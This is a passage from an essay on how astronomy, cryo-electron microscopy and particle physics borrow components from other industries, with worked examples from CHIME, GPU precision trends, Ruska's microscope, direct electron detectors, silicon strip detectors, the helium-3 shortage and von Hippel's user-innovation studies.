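The Very Large Array has 27 dishes and therefore 351 pairs. CHIME, a radio telescope in British Columbia best known for detecting brief flashes called fast radio bursts, has 1,024 small antennas above four long, fixed reflectors shaped like half-pipes. Each antenna delivers two signals, one for each orientation of the radio wave. That makes 2,048 signals, and

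$$\frac{2048\times 2047}{2}\approx 2.1\ \text{million pairs}$$

CHIME observes a band of frequencies 400 megahertz wide, which takes 400 million samples a second from each signal to record. Each sample is a complex number (two ordinary numbers that together give the wave's strength and timing), and multiplying two of them and adding the product to a running total takes eight simple operations. The correlator must therefore perform

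$$2.1\times10^{6}\times 4\times10^{8}\times 8\approx 7\times10^{15}$$

operations a second, or seven million billion. If CHIME had twice as many antennas, it would collect twice as much radiation, but the correlator would have to do four times as much work. The digitisers and the channel-splitting would only double, so the total cost rises somewhat less steeply than the square until the multiplications dominate.

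A correlator that is four times as powerful can serve only twice as many antennas. In the instrument model, this means array size has an elasticity of one half with respect to computing power. If the computing power available for a fixed budget doubles every two years, the affordable number of antennas doubles every four. That is slower than chips improve but much faster than steel and concrete do, which is why arrays of many small antennas have become attractive.

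When antennas are identical and evenly spaced, a fast Fourier transform can combine their signals without the number of operations growing as the square of the number of antennas. CHIME uses one to search for bursts. This method is less flexible, because it is hard to correct for one faulty or slightly displaced antenna after the signals have been mixed.

### Parts from phones, games and disks

CHIME's builders bought much of what they needed from mass markets. The telescope's frequencies overlap with those of mobile phones, so its antenna amplifiers could use cheap low-noise components from the phone industry. Graphics processors (GPUs) do the multiplications.

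These chips were first developed for video games. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to work out the colours of millions of pixels dozens of times a second, and the calculation for one pixel hardly depends on the others. Makers such as NVIDIA and AMD therefore put thousands of simple arithmetic units side by side on one chip. The same layout suits a correlator, because the calculation for each pair of antennas doesn't depend on the results for other pairs. It also suits AI, which is a far more profitable use, and image reconstruction in electron microscopy. CHIME uses 1,024 graphics chips, one for each frequency channel. AMD also sold chips of the same design to gamers.

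The scientists designed the reflectors, the antennas, the software, and the circuit boards that digitise the signals and split them into channels. They also got several times as much useful work out of AMD's chips, which worked with 32 bits at a time, by packing several four-bit multiplications into each 32-bit one. Four bits are enough for each number because radio signals from space are mostly noise, and averaging millions of samples recovers the precision that any single sample lacks.

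Commercial disks matter most when antennas are too far apart to connect by cable. In 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope, which made the first picture of a black hole's shadow, combined eight telescopes from Hawaii to the South Pole. Eight telescopes make only 28 pairs, so multiplying their signals was comparatively easy. Moving about 5 petabytes of data was harder. The team recorded the data on ordinary commercial hard drives and flew them to two correlators, in Massachusetts and Germany. In most drives the reading head floats on a cushion of air, and the air on a high mountain is too thin to support it. But manufacturers had begun selling sealed, helium-filled drives for data centres, and these worked. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Haystack Observatory designed the recorders that wrote to many drives at once, and atomic clocks at each site kept the recordings synchronized.

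Adaptive optics has drawn on the same suppliers. Keck now has a controller that runs on graphics processors. Kurczynski and Milojević describe how an NSF centre worked with industry to develop deformable mirrors that can hold a thousand or more actuators. Scientists borrowed the manufacturing process from chip factories and helped pay for the new product.

### When the main customer wants something else

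Astronomers also use supercomputers to simulate what they cannot watch, such as the collapse of a star or the growth of a galaxy. These simulations need much more precision than a correlator does, so they usually use FP64, or double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. If a program stored the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, in 32 bits, the value could change only in steps of 16 kilometres, and the program would ignore any movement of less than 8 kilometres. With 64 bits, it would register a movement of a few hundredths of a millimetre. Rounding errors like these add up over the millions of steps in a simulation.

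Games never needed 64-bit precision, but for a time scientists were important enough customers that chipmakers added it. In *Double-Precision Tensor Cores Speed High-Performance Computing*, Gupta advertises that an earlier generation of NVIDIA chips sped up 64-bit work by up to 2.5 times. AI has since become the main market. AI models can run on numbers of eight or even four bits, and chipmakers have given more and more of each chip to units that handle those.

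The table gives the 64-bit speed of recent chips without software tricks. The figures come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026). The last column divides the 64-bit speed by the rate at which the chip can fetch data from memory.

| Chip | 64-bit operations per second | Data from memory per second | Operations per byte |
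|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 trillion | 8 terabytes | 5 |
| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 1.3 trillion | 8 terabytes | 0.16 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 33 trillion | 22 terabytes | 1.5 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 79 trillion | 8 terabytes | 10 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 5 trillion | 23.3 terabytes | 0.21 |

NVIDIA cut 64-bit speed by a factor of 30 between two versions of the same generation, and AMD cut it by a factor of 16 from one generation to the next. Rubin recovers most of NVIDIA's loss, but according to TechBriefly (2026), its 64-bit speed is still slightly lower than that of the H100, then four years old.

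Slower arithmetic doesn't always slow a simulation down. Many programs spend most of their time waiting for data, and AI has given chipmakers a strong reason to speed up memory. Matsuoka gives the example of a program that updates each point of a grid from its neighbours and performs about half an operation for every byte it fetches. Memory limits this program to 4 trillion operations a second on a B200 and 11 trillion on Rubin. Rubin's arithmetic units can handle that rate, so the simulation runs nearly three times as fast as on the B200. On a B300 it reaches only 1.3 trillion, because the arithmetic units can't keep up with the memory.

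Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific code on AMD's 2025 chips and found that memory limited most of the code. They calculate that arithmetic would become the limit for about 50 of the 131 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. So for most of their examples, Rubin is still an improvement that AI customers have largely paid for, while the MI455X would be a poor choice.

The shift toward low-precision hardware worries people who simulate galaxies, but it helps people who build radio arrays, because correlators already used four-bit numbers before AI made them popular. John Romein of the Dutch radio astronomy institute ASTRON has written a correlator for the low-precision units that NVIDIA added for AI, and it runs several times faster than earlier versions on graphics processors.

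### How well software fills the gap

A chip with fast low-precision units can imitate precise arithmetic by breaking each long number into short ones. The usual method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) this way is the Ozaki scheme. Its newer version uses remainders. To multiply 12 by 13, one can divide both by 7, 8 and 9 and keep the remainders, which are 5, 4 and 3 for 12 and 6, 5 and 4 for 13. Multiplying these in pairs and dividing the products by 7, 8 and 9 again leaves remainders of 2, 4 and 3. The only number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) with those remainders is 156, the right answer. None of these steps multiplied a number above 8. For 64-bit accuracy, the scheme needs about 15 or 16 divisors close to 256, so it replaces one high-precision matrix multiplication with about 16 fast low-precision ones.

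Emulation works well for large matrices. On a B200, Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied matrices with 16,384 rows and columns at 131 trillion operations a second by emulation, compared with 36 trillion using the chip's own 64-bit units. On a system with B300 chips, emulation reached 74 trillion, compared with 1.1 trillion for the native units. The emulated results were also identical on chips from both makers, whereas the native results differed slightly.

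Emulation works poorly on small matrices because splitting the numbers and putting them back together takes time. On matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the B200 was three and a half times slower with emulation than without. Emulation also roughly tripled the memory that the largest problems needed, and *Ozaki scheme*, an online reference page, notes that memory already limits many simulations.

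The accuracy of emulation depends on the data. In one test using code from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, Świrydowicz and colleagues rescaled the two matrices in opposite ways, which should have left their product unchanged. The native result stayed the same, but the emulated one drifted and became badly wrong once the scaling factors ranged from about $2^{-34}$ to $2^{34}$, because small numbers lost their digits when they shared a scale with huge ones. NVIDIA's own library has safeguards that switch back to the native units in such cases, according to a talk by its engineer Bayraktar (2025). On a B300, though, the native units are dozens of times slower.

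The biggest disagreement is over how much scientific computing consists of multiplying large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of supercomputing. All of them work for AMD, which sells a rival chip with strong 64-bit units. Their estimate is based on eleven programs, too few to give a percentage for a whole field. Ten of the programs do not spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, and the eleventh appears to be Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers. They do not include Quantum ESPRESSO, a widely used program for simulating materials. NVIDIA reports that it runs 1.5 times as fast with emulation and that its results agree to 12 significant digits.

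Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre, thinks emulation can go much further. He argues that most standard calculations in simulation can be rewritten as matrix multiplications and run at the full speed of the memory. But this is largely a prediction from a model. For Rubin, the model allows 473 trillion operations a second, more than twice the 200 trillion that NVIDIA advertises. He also concedes some exceptions, such as the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which researchers use to simulate turbulence and gravity. In software alone, it would run five to seven times slower than the memory allows. So far, emulation is a good replacement for large matrix problems but is unproven for nearly everything else.

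It also leaves scientists dependent on decisions chipmakers make for AI. Many early programs used the units for eight-bit whole numbers, which NVIDIA then cut sharply on the B300. In tests by Świrydowicz and colleagues, this kind of emulation slowed from 127 trillion operations a second on the B200 to 9 trillion on the B300. Programmers had to move to another eight-bit format, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) already proposes a version for four-bit numbers, on the principle that emulation should use whichever format is fastest at the time.

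Both makers deny that they are abandoning 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA did so in a December 2025 interview, according to a reseller's account, HSSL Technologies' *NVIDIA Reaffirms Commitment to FP64 as Future GPUs Target Stronger HPC Performance* (2025). In November 2026 the company announced Rubin HPC, a chip for simulation. It will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with 28,672 in the current Rubin, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026). But *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the chip is not due until 2028 and that NVIDIA has not disclosed its 64-bit speed. AMD's MI430X should arrive in 2027, and the company calls it the fastest 64-bit graphics processor ever built (Amir, 2026, *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*).

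National laboratories and engineering firms buy enough supercomputers to justify designing a separate chip with 64-bit units, so they are in a stronger position than the few observatories that still want CCDs. But they will probably pay more than they did when scientists and AI customers used the same chip. AI customers paid for most of that chip's development, and scientists got their 64-bit units almost for free. With a separate chip, the people who need it have to cover at least part of its cost.

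## Microscopes and particle detectors

Harwit thought that astronomy imports its tools because it has few practical benefits to attract money. Medicine and chemistry have many such benefits, so if he was right, microscope builders should need fewer components that somebody else paid for.

### An oscillograph that became a microscope

In 1928 Adolf Matthias, a professor in Berlin, set up a small group to develop a better cathode-ray oscillograph. In this device, a beam of electrons in a vacuum tube draws a trace on a fluorescent screen. Engineers wanted it for recording very fast electrical events in power stations and on high-voltage lines. Max Knoll led the group, and its youngest member was Ernst Ruska, an electrical engineering student.

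The trace had to be thin and bright, so the group used a short coil of wire carrying a current to focus the spreading beam into a small spot. Ruska's Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Electron Microscope and of Electron Microscopy* (1986), mentions an oscillograph of 1905 that had such a coil, and physicists had focused such beams with magnets as early as 1869. Nobody knew exactly how the coil worked until Hans Busch, in Jena, calculated the electrons' paths in 1927. He found that its magnetic field acts on an electron beam as a convex glass lens acts on light. His theory agreed poorly with measurements he had made 16 years earlier, which may be why he never tried to make a picture with a coil.

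In 1929 Ruska used a coil to produce sharp, magnified images of a hole 0.3 millimetres across. In April 1931 he put another coil behind it to enlarge the image again, as a light microscope does with its two sets of lenses. The pair magnified a platinum grid about 17 times, roughly as much as a strong magnifying glass can. The beam needed was strong enough to burn such grids to cinders.

Ruska needed a stronger lens to magnify more. Busch's formula implied that a coil focuses more strongly if its field is confined to a short stretch of the beam. Ruska therefore wrapped the coil in iron, leaving only a narrow ring-shaped gap on the inside for the field to escape. He and his friend Bodo von Borries developed this into the *pole-piece lens*, and by 1933 the lens had a focal length of 3 millimetres. His next microscope magnified 12,000 times. When he gave his lecture, all magnetic electron microscopes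 still used the pole-piece lens.

The physics that now justifies the instrument played no part in its invention. Knoll and Ruska simply hoped that electrons were very small. Only in the summer of 1931 did Ruska hear that electrons behave as waves, and he was disappointed at first, because the wavelength of light is what limits a light microscope. Then he worked out that the electron's wavelength was about 100,000 times shorter. In 1932 he and Knoll estimated the finest detail an electron microscope could resolve by dividing the wavelength by the angle of the cone of electrons that the lens accepts:

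$$d \approx \frac{\lambda}{\alpha} = \frac{0.044\ \text{Å}}{0.02} = 2.2\ \text{Å}$$

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a molecule are one or two ångströms apart. A light microscope cannot resolve details smaller than about 2,000 Å. In 1932, Max Knoll and Ernst Ruska estimated that an electron microscope could resolve details as small as 2.2 Å. Most experts thought this was unrealistic, and electron microscopes took 40 years to reach it.

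According to Ruska's account, the tube, the vacuum technique, the coil and the theory of the coil all existed before him, and power engineering paid for the laboratory where he learned to use them. Even the iron casing began as an improvement to the oscillograph. The pole-piece lens and the decision to form images in two stages came from work on the microscope itself.

The electron microscope was funded differently from astronomical instruments. For three years nobody would pay for a practical instrument, and Knoll and Ruska took jobs in television. Then in 1936 Richard Siebeck, the director of a Berlin clinic, wrote an assessment of what the microscope could do for research into disease. It impressed Siemens and Zeiss, and Ruska's group chose Siemens. The chemical company IG Farben ordered four instruments before Siemens had built one. So Harwit's explanation fits the later development,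 which companies funded for its practical benefits, but those benefits did not help the inventors get the original parts.

### Why pictures of proteins were blurred

An electron beam that burns platinum does far more damage to a protein. Electrons break the bonds in biological molecules, so microscopists can use only a few dozen per square ångström before destroying the sample. The resulting image is so noisy that the molecule is barely visible.

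Electron cryo-microscopy, or cryo-EM, gets around this by freezing many copies of a molecule and averaging their images. Jacques Dubochet and his colleagues in Heidelberg worked out how to freeze the samples in the early 1980s. They put a drop of solution on a small grid, blotted it to a thin film and plunged it into liquid ethane, so the water solidified into a glass without forming crystals. Joachim Frank and Marin van Heel developed ways to sort the noisy images by viewing direction, average each group and combine the averages into a three-dimensional map. Noise falls with the square root of the number of images averaged, so averaging 10,000 images reduces it 100-fold.

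But averaging cannot restore detail that is missing from every image. Henderson (2017), in *From electron crystallography to single particle cryoEM*, the lecture he gave when he shared a Nobel Prize with Dubochet and Frank, describes the loss with a single number, the B-factor, which is larger when the images are more blurred. To reach a resolution of $d$ ångströms, the number of images needed grows roughly as

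$$N \propto e^{B/(2d^2)}$$

The best structure of 1997 had a B-factor, a measure of blur, of about 500. Improving the resolution of such a map from 10 to 4 Å would take about 500,000 times as many images. With a B-factor of 100, typical of good recent work, it takes only 14 times as many. Before the blur was reduced, most maps showed each part of a protein as a featureless lump, and people called the field "blobology".

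Photographic film was the best recording medium for electron microscopes until 2012. It had to dry for weeks before use, because moisture spoiled the vacuum and settled as ice on the specimen, and someone had to develop and scan it after use. *Characterizing the resolution and throughput of the Apollo direct electron detector* reports that CCD cameras removed this work and raised output from hundreds of images a day to thousands. Their images were worse than film's, however. Electrons would soon have damaged a CCD, so a layer of phosphor first turned each electron into a flash of light, and glass fibres carried the light to the chip. The light spread out on the way, and some of it was lost.

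Fast electrons made matters worse for both. Microscopists prefer to accelerate electrons through 300,000 volts because the faster electrons pass through thicker ice and are easier to focus well. McMullan, Faruqi and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of optimal performance at 300 keV of three direct electron detectors*, explain that such an electron leaves little energy where it enters the detector, and the amount varies widely. The electron then scatters through the material, leaving a track, and may bounce back and produce a second signal elsewhere.

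### A camera that counts electrons

A direct electron detector uses a thin CMOS sensor without a phosphor. Each electron passes through the sensor and frees a small cloud of charge, which the amplifier in the nearest pixel registers. The electron could travel more than 300 micrometres in silicon, so manufacturers grind away the back of the chip until no more than about 50 micrometres remain. Most electrons then leave the chip before they can scatter far. The camera's designers also have to keep the housing well behind the chip, or make it of light elements such as carbon, to stop electrons from bouncing back off it.

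The usual measure of such a camera is its *detective quantum efficiency*, the square of the signal-to-noise ratio in the picture divided by the square of the ratio in the arriving beam. A perfect camera scores 1. One that scores 0.25 gives a picture as noisy as if three-quarters of the electrons had never arrived, and a longer exposure can't make up the loss when the specimen is fragile.

One electron produces a signal 20 to 50 times larger than the readout noise, so these cameras rarely miss one. But some electrons leave several times as much charge as others and count for too much in the picture. Given the spread that McMullan and colleagues measured, this effect alone would limit the efficiency to between about a third and a half. Counting each electron once solves this problem. Gatan's K2 camera took 400 frames a second, and at the beam strength used, each frame contained only one electron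 for every 360 pixels, so the electrons appeared as separate spots. The camera replaced each spot with a mark of fixed size.

All three direct detectors in the comparison beat film. The K2 was best for coarse detail, but the Falcon II, which simply added up the charge, was better for the finest detail.

Fast frames also make it possible to correct for movement in the sample. The beam makes the frozen sample shift and buckle, and the molecules move with it. If a molecule drifts by 10 Å during an exposure, photographic film blurs any detail finer than that. If the camera divides the exposure into 40 frames, the molecule drifts only about 0.25 Å in each one, and a computer can align the frames before adding them. *Direct detection pays off for electron cryo-microscopy* reports an early success, in which Bai and colleagues tracked the movements of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, and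 reached near-atomic resolution with only about 30,000 images.

### Where the cameras came from

Wasi Faruqi, at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, had been trying to build a better electron camera since the 1990s. This led him to Renato Turchetta at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory near Oxford, who was studying CMOS sensors as detectors of charged particles. In 2002 Turchetta brought one to Cambridge. It detected electrons very well, but the beam quickly ruined it. The two groups spent about seven years making the pixels resistant to radiation and thinning the chip, and the microscope manufacturer FEI then sold the result as the Falcon.

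Gatan's K2 camera drew on work by Peter Denes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to the Molecular Foundry's *Foundry Work Brings Nobel-Winning Cryo-EM into Sharper Focus* (2017), he had designed his detector for materials science, and it had to be fast to capture moving atoms. That speed, meant for filming defects as they spread through a solid, also gave biologists the high frame rate they needed to correct for motion.

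The chip industry contributed the manufacturing process. McMullan and colleagues note that standard CMOS imaging technology can produce large, uniform sensors with 16 million pixels or more. No biology laboratory could have developed that process, but the sensors also had to survive an electron beam, which no phone maker would have wanted. Whether the cameras count as imports therefore depends again on where the boundary is drawn. They came from outside biology, but only the manufacturing process came from outside science.

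The arrangement has hardly changed. *A 5000 Fps, 4 Megapixel, Radiation-Tolerant, Wafer-Scale CMOS Image Sensor* (Scott, Bauzà and colleagues, January 2026) describes a new sensor for cryo-EM that fills an entire 200-millimetre silicon wafer. Turchetta, now at a company in Barcelona, is a co-author. The team designed the sensor for electrons accelerated through 100,000 volts, which takes a much cheaper microscope, and had it made in a standard image-sensor process.

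### How much of the gain did the cameras bring?

Henderson's laboratory chose the enzyme β-galactosidase as a difficult test case in 1997, and its record shows what each change was worth.

| Method | Resolution | What a map at this level shows |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 11 Å | Outlines of the protein |
| Direct detector | 6 Å | Coiled stretches of the protein chain |
| Direct detector and the program RELION | 3.8 Å | Most of the path of the chain |
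| The same kind of camera at higher magnification (2015) | 2.2 Å | Side chains, and nearly single water molecules |

The detector improved the resolution by a factor of 1.8, RELION by 1.6 and the last step by 1.7. If these steps were independent, the detector, which was the imported component, would account for a little more than a third of the gain. They are not independent, because RELION estimates the direction of each molecule from its image and does this better when the image is sharp, so it would have achieved less with film. The factor of 1.8 also does not reflect the detector alone, because the film images used slower electrons, accelerated by 80,000 volts.

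In another of Henderson's examples, his colleague Peter Rosenthal froze a sample of a large enzyme complex in 2001. It stayed in liquid nitrogen for 14 years, until a microscopist imaged it with a Falcon II camera and could see every molecule clearly. The specimen had not improved since 2001. The freezing method was essential, but it had been ready for decades and became much more useful only with better cameras.

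Even with film, Hong Zhou's group reached a resolution of 3.5 Å in 2013 for the protein shell of the hepatitis B virus. That shell is highly symmetrical, so every image contains many copies of the same unit, but the group still had to collect thousands of images. The new cameras need far fewer. *High-resolution cryo-EM using a common LaB6 120-keV electron microscope* adds that materials scientists already had better electron sources and optics, and concludes that the detectors were probably the critical innovation.

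Biologists wrote the analysis programs themselves, but they now run them on graphics processors, which can compare an image with many possible views of the molecule at once. These chips came into use too late to explain the jump in resolution, since RELION, one of the programs, appeared in 2012 for ordinary processors and its version for graphics processors followed around 2016. The chips mainly made the analysis faster, which let people solve more structures.

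Those numbers changed abruptly. The counts up to 2016 come from RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, which covers the public archive of protein structures. The 2025 figure comes from Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026), in *Cryo-EM*. It counts structures submitted, whereas the earlier figures count structures released.

| Period | Structures per year from electron microscopy | Average growth per year |
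|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2012 | 25 to 67 | 10% |
| 2012 to 2016 | 67 to 412 | 57% |
| 2016 to 2025 | 412 to about 7,200 | 37% |

A single better component would normally produce one jump, but here fast growth continued for more than a decade. Much of that growth must be due to better software and to laboratories buying microscopes once the method was shown to work, so the table overstates how much the technology itself has improved. X-ray crystallography, the older method, has levelled off at about 10,000 structures a year, and *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* predicts that cryo-EM will match it at the end of 2026 or during 2027.

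Cryo-EM is already ahead of X-ray crystallography for proteins that sit in cell membranes, which are hard to crystallise. Henderson and Hasnain (2026), in *CryoEM in the fast lane of structural biology*, counted 8,386 membrane protein structures from cryo-EM by April 2026 and 6,170 from X-rays. X-ray crystallography is still far ahead in fine detail, with 5,266 structures of all kinds between 1.0 and 1.2 Å. Cryo-EM has three, all of ferritin, an unusually rigid and symmetrical protein.

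The main limit on cryo-EM has meanwhile moved from the camera to the specimen. Henderson concluded in 2017 that most of the remaining blur came from physical movement in the first moments of an exposure, which is also when the molecules are least damaged. The likely causes are stresses frozen into the ice and fragments of broken molecules pushing on their surroundings. A better camera can only follow this movement, so preventing it is up to the people who prepare specimens. The camera and the specimen are complements, so the imported sensor brought a large gain when the camera was the weakest part, but the sensor's next improvement will probably bring less.

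### Silicon strips and the chip industry's process

Turchetta's sensors belong to a family of silicon detectors that particle physicists had used since about 1980. The simplest kind is the strip detector, a slice of very pure silicon about 0.3 millimetres thick, with long, narrow diodes side by side on its surface. A voltage across the slice clears it of free charge. A charged particle passing through knocks electrons loose along its path, and the voltage pulls the charge to the nearest strips within 20 nanoseconds, according to the particle physics laboratory CERN. The strip that delivers a pulse shows where the particle crossed.

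If only one strip responds, the particle could have crossed anywhere within its width $p$, and the typical error is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{12}}$$

Strips 50 micrometres apart give a precision of 14 micrometres. When two strips share the charge, comparing their pulses locates the particle more precisely, and a group in Munich had reached 5 micrometres by 1983. With several detectors in a row, physicists can draw each particle's track and extend it backwards. They wanted this precision to find particles containing a charm quark, which usually travel a few millimetres at most before they decay. Tracks that begin slightly away from the main collision reveal the decay. The older wire chambers and bubble chambers were too coarse or too slow to show it.

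Physicists had measured the energy of particles with silicon diodes since the late 1950s, and engineers at Philips had patented a version divided into small segments in 1966, but such segmented detectors were difficult to manufacture. Heijne (2008), in *1980, a revolution in silicon detectors, from energy spectrometer to radiation imager*, recalls that suppliers usually made round diodes and sealed the edges with glue, using methods they kept secret.

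Chipmakers had a far better method, the *planar process*. They heat a wafer in a furnace until a layer of oxide covers it, use light to print a pattern, and etch windows through the oxide. They then shoot ions through the windows to form diodes and add metal contacts. The pattern can have any shape, with details smaller than a micrometre. But a chip uses only the top few micrometres of the silicon, whereas a particle detector uses the full thickness, and impurities anywhere in it would let a current leak through and hide the signal. It was not obvious that detector silicon would stay pure enough after being heated in the furnace.

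Josef Kemmer showed that it would. According to KETEK's *Company Founder*, he was a radiochemist who ran the detector laboratory in the physics department of the Technical University of Munich. In 1980 he published diodes with a leakage current below 5 billionths of an ampere per square centimetre, at least 100 times less than the usual kind. His silicon even seemed purer after processing than before. Kemmer cut a step into the oxide to protect the edges of the diodes and used hydrogen chloride in the furnace, but Paul Zandveld at Philips had already used similar techniques. Heijne suspects that cleaner rooms and better equipment made most of the difference. If so, the chip industry supplied much of Kemmer's improvement as well as the process, and his own contribution was to recognise and prove that the process had become good enough for detectors.

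Paul Burger, at the company Enertec, turned Kemmer's laboratory method into a product that any physicist could order. Heijne had worked with Burger and wrote his history for Burger's retirement, so he may be generous about Burger's role, but the commercial effect is clear. Other suppliers soon followed, and detector systems grew from a few square centimetres to more than 100 square metres.

Silicon detectors never became cheap the way chips did. A chipmaker cuts costs by packing the same circuit into less silicon. A detector has to cover an area, so it needs as much silicon as ever, and its price fell only five- to tenfold in about 30 years. Physicists got the precision of chipmaking but only a small part of its falling cost, which shows that a science may not get every benefit of a process it imports from industry.

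Every strip also needs its own amplifier. With strips 10 centimetres long and 0.1 millimetres apart, one square metre of detector has

$$\frac{1\ \text{m}^2}{0.1\ \text{m}\times 0.0001\ \text{m}} = 100{,}000\ \text{strips}$$

The early experiments built their amplifiers from separate transistors, and one at CERN used fewer by connecting only every third or sixth strip. Nobody could have wired up a square metre that way, so physicists designed their own readout chips, typically with 128 amplifiers each. They mounted the chips at the edge of the silicon, where the short connections also reduced noise. The particle physicist Frank Hartmann (2011) credits miniature electronics with making large, dense silicon systems possible at LEP, the collider that CERN opened in 1989. As with the cryo-EM cameras, scientists designed the chips themselves but borrowed the factory process from outside industry.

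### A gas from nuclear warheads

Neutrons have no charge, so they pass through silicon without leaving a trail. A neutron detector needs a substance that absorbs the neutron and emits charged particles. For decades the preferred substance was helium-3, a rare form of helium. It is not poisonous or radioactive, and a simple metal tube filled with it makes an excellent detector.

Nearly all of the helium-3 came from nuclear weapons. Warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, half of which turns into helium-3 every 12.3 years. The weapons programme has to remove the helium-3 to keep the tritium pure, and the US government auctioned what it collected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Helium-3 Shortage* (2011), the stockpile reached about 235,000 litres in 2001.

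After the attacks of 11 September that year, the government began installing neutron detectors at its borders to catch smuggled nuclear material. Medical researchers were also using more of the gas to image patients' lungs. By 2010 only about 50,000 litres were left. Warheads produced about 8,000 litres a year. If that rate had held throughout, users were taking roughly 28,000 litres a year, three and a half times the new supply. A large share went to science. Physics Today's *Communications failure at DOE blamed for causing helium-3 crunch* reports that a single research centre, the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, received 34,000 litres.

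The auction price of helium-3 was unrelated to the cost of making more, so it stayed between about $40 and $85 a litre while the stockpile emptied and gave no warning. Producing tritium just to obtain helium-3 would have cost $11,000 to $18,000 per litre of helium-3, and after twelve years of extra production the increase in yearly supply would have been only half its eventual size. Nobody was monitoring the stockpile either. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that no part of the Department of Energy was responsible for managing helium-3, and the weapons programme thought the size of the stockpile was secret.

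The shortage came to light in June 2008, when a company making border detectors could not buy enough gas to fulfil its contract. In 2009 the government stopped the auctions, refused any more helium-3 for border detectors and began rationing the rest. Some researchers got less than they had planned for, or none, and prices outside the ration rose to as much as $2,000 a litre. Existing detectors kept working, since a sealed tube uses up hardly any of its gas, but expansion stopped, as one would expect when the supply of a material depends on somebody else's needs.

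The main replacements for helium-3 are boron-10 and lithium-6, which also absorb neutrons and give off charged particles. In 2011 GAO assessed such detectors for border posts and research centres. They are harder to build than helium-3 detectors. Boron is a solid, and the charged particles can escape only from a very thin coating, which stops just a few percent of the neutrons. A good boron detector therefore needs many coated layers instead of a single tube of helium-3. Lithium-6 goes into materials that give off light, so detectors that use it also need light sensors.

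Some low-temperature physicists had no substitute for helium-3, which they mix with ordinary helium to cool their experiments to a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. When the government rationed helium-3, it gave first priority to uses without a substitute.

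## What scientists invent themselves, and what industry takes from them

Physicists bought their silicon from industry and their helium-3 from a weapons programme, but they designed many of the detectors themselves. In the 1970s Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced who had invented the improvements in four kinds of scientific instrument. Most of the inventors were scientists who wanted to use the improved instruments. His finding is probably the best evidence against the claim that outside industries drove the progress of instruments.

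### Who invents a new function

Von Hippel's *The Dominant Role of Users in the Scientific Instrument Innovation Process* (1976) covered the transmission electron microscope and three instruments that chemists use to analyse samples: the gas chromatograph, the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer and the ultraviolet spectrophotometer. He included the first instrument of each type and later improvements that gave users a gain in function, provided each had reached the market. He credited an improvement to users if a user had invented it, built a prototype and used it before any company sold one.

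| Importance | Innovations with a known source | Developed by users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of its type | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Major improvement | 44 | 36 | 82% |
| Minor improvement | 46 | 32 | 70% |
| All | 94 | 72 | 77% |

The sample also included 17 minor improvements whose source he could not establish. The innovating users were mostly university researchers, according to TU Delft's *Sources of innovation*. When a user had made the prototype, the manufacturer made it more reliable, easier to produce and more convenient, without changing how it worked.

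Users did less well in a later study. *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation* (Riggs and von Hippel, 1994) examined 64 innovations in Auger and ESCA instruments, which identify the elements on the surface of a solid. Auger instruments fire electrons at the sample and ESCA instruments fire X-rays. Both measure the energy of the electrons that come out, which depends on the element they came from. Electrons from more than a few nanometres down lose energy on the way out, so the measurement mainly detects elements at the surface.

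Von Hippel's later chapter *Users' Low-Cost Innovation Niches* (2005) breaks down the results:

| Type of improvement | Innovations | By users | By manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | 17 | 82% | 18% |
| Better sensitivity, resolution or accuracy | 23 | 48% | 52% |
| More convenience or reliability | 24 | 13% | 87% |

These percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 3 innovations by users, or 28 of the 64. That is 44 percent, compared with 77 percent in the earlier study. Part of the difference arises because the 1976 study looked for gains in function, while the later one also counted improvements in convenience. Without those, the users' share in the later study rises to 25 of 40, or 63 percent.

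The middle row matters most here because sensitivity and resolution are the usual measures of progress in telescopes and microscopes. Users and manufacturers contributed about equally to improving them. With only 23 cases, the users' true share could easily be a third or two-thirds, but the result gives little support to the idea that scientists do nearly everything themselves.

Von Hippel explains the pattern by how hard it is to pass on information. He and a colleague studied a machine that used a camera to place chips on circuit boards. It worked in the developers' laboratory but kept failing in the factory, because some of the factory's boards were light yellow and all the samples sent to the developers had been green. The factory staff knew that the colour varied but didn't know that it mattered. A scientist who modifies an instrument for an experiment already knows this kind of detail,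 while a manufacturer knows more about production. Riggs and von Hippel also found that scientifically important innovations tended to come from users and commercially important ones from manufacturers, so profit may explain some of the pattern too.

### Why inventors can still depend on imports

Von Hippel credits four instruments entirely to users, including the transmission electron microscope. Ruska built it in a laboratory set up to improve oscillographs, using vacuum tubes and magnetic coils that engineers had developed for other purposes. Von Hippel is right that a user invented the microscope, but most of its parts already existed for other uses.

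In the instrument model, the constant $a$ represents scientists' skill and $T$ represents outside technology. Von Hippel tallied who made each innovation. His figures don't measure $\beta$, which is how much faster innovations come when outside technology improves. Users could have made every innovation on his list whether $\beta$ was zero or large.

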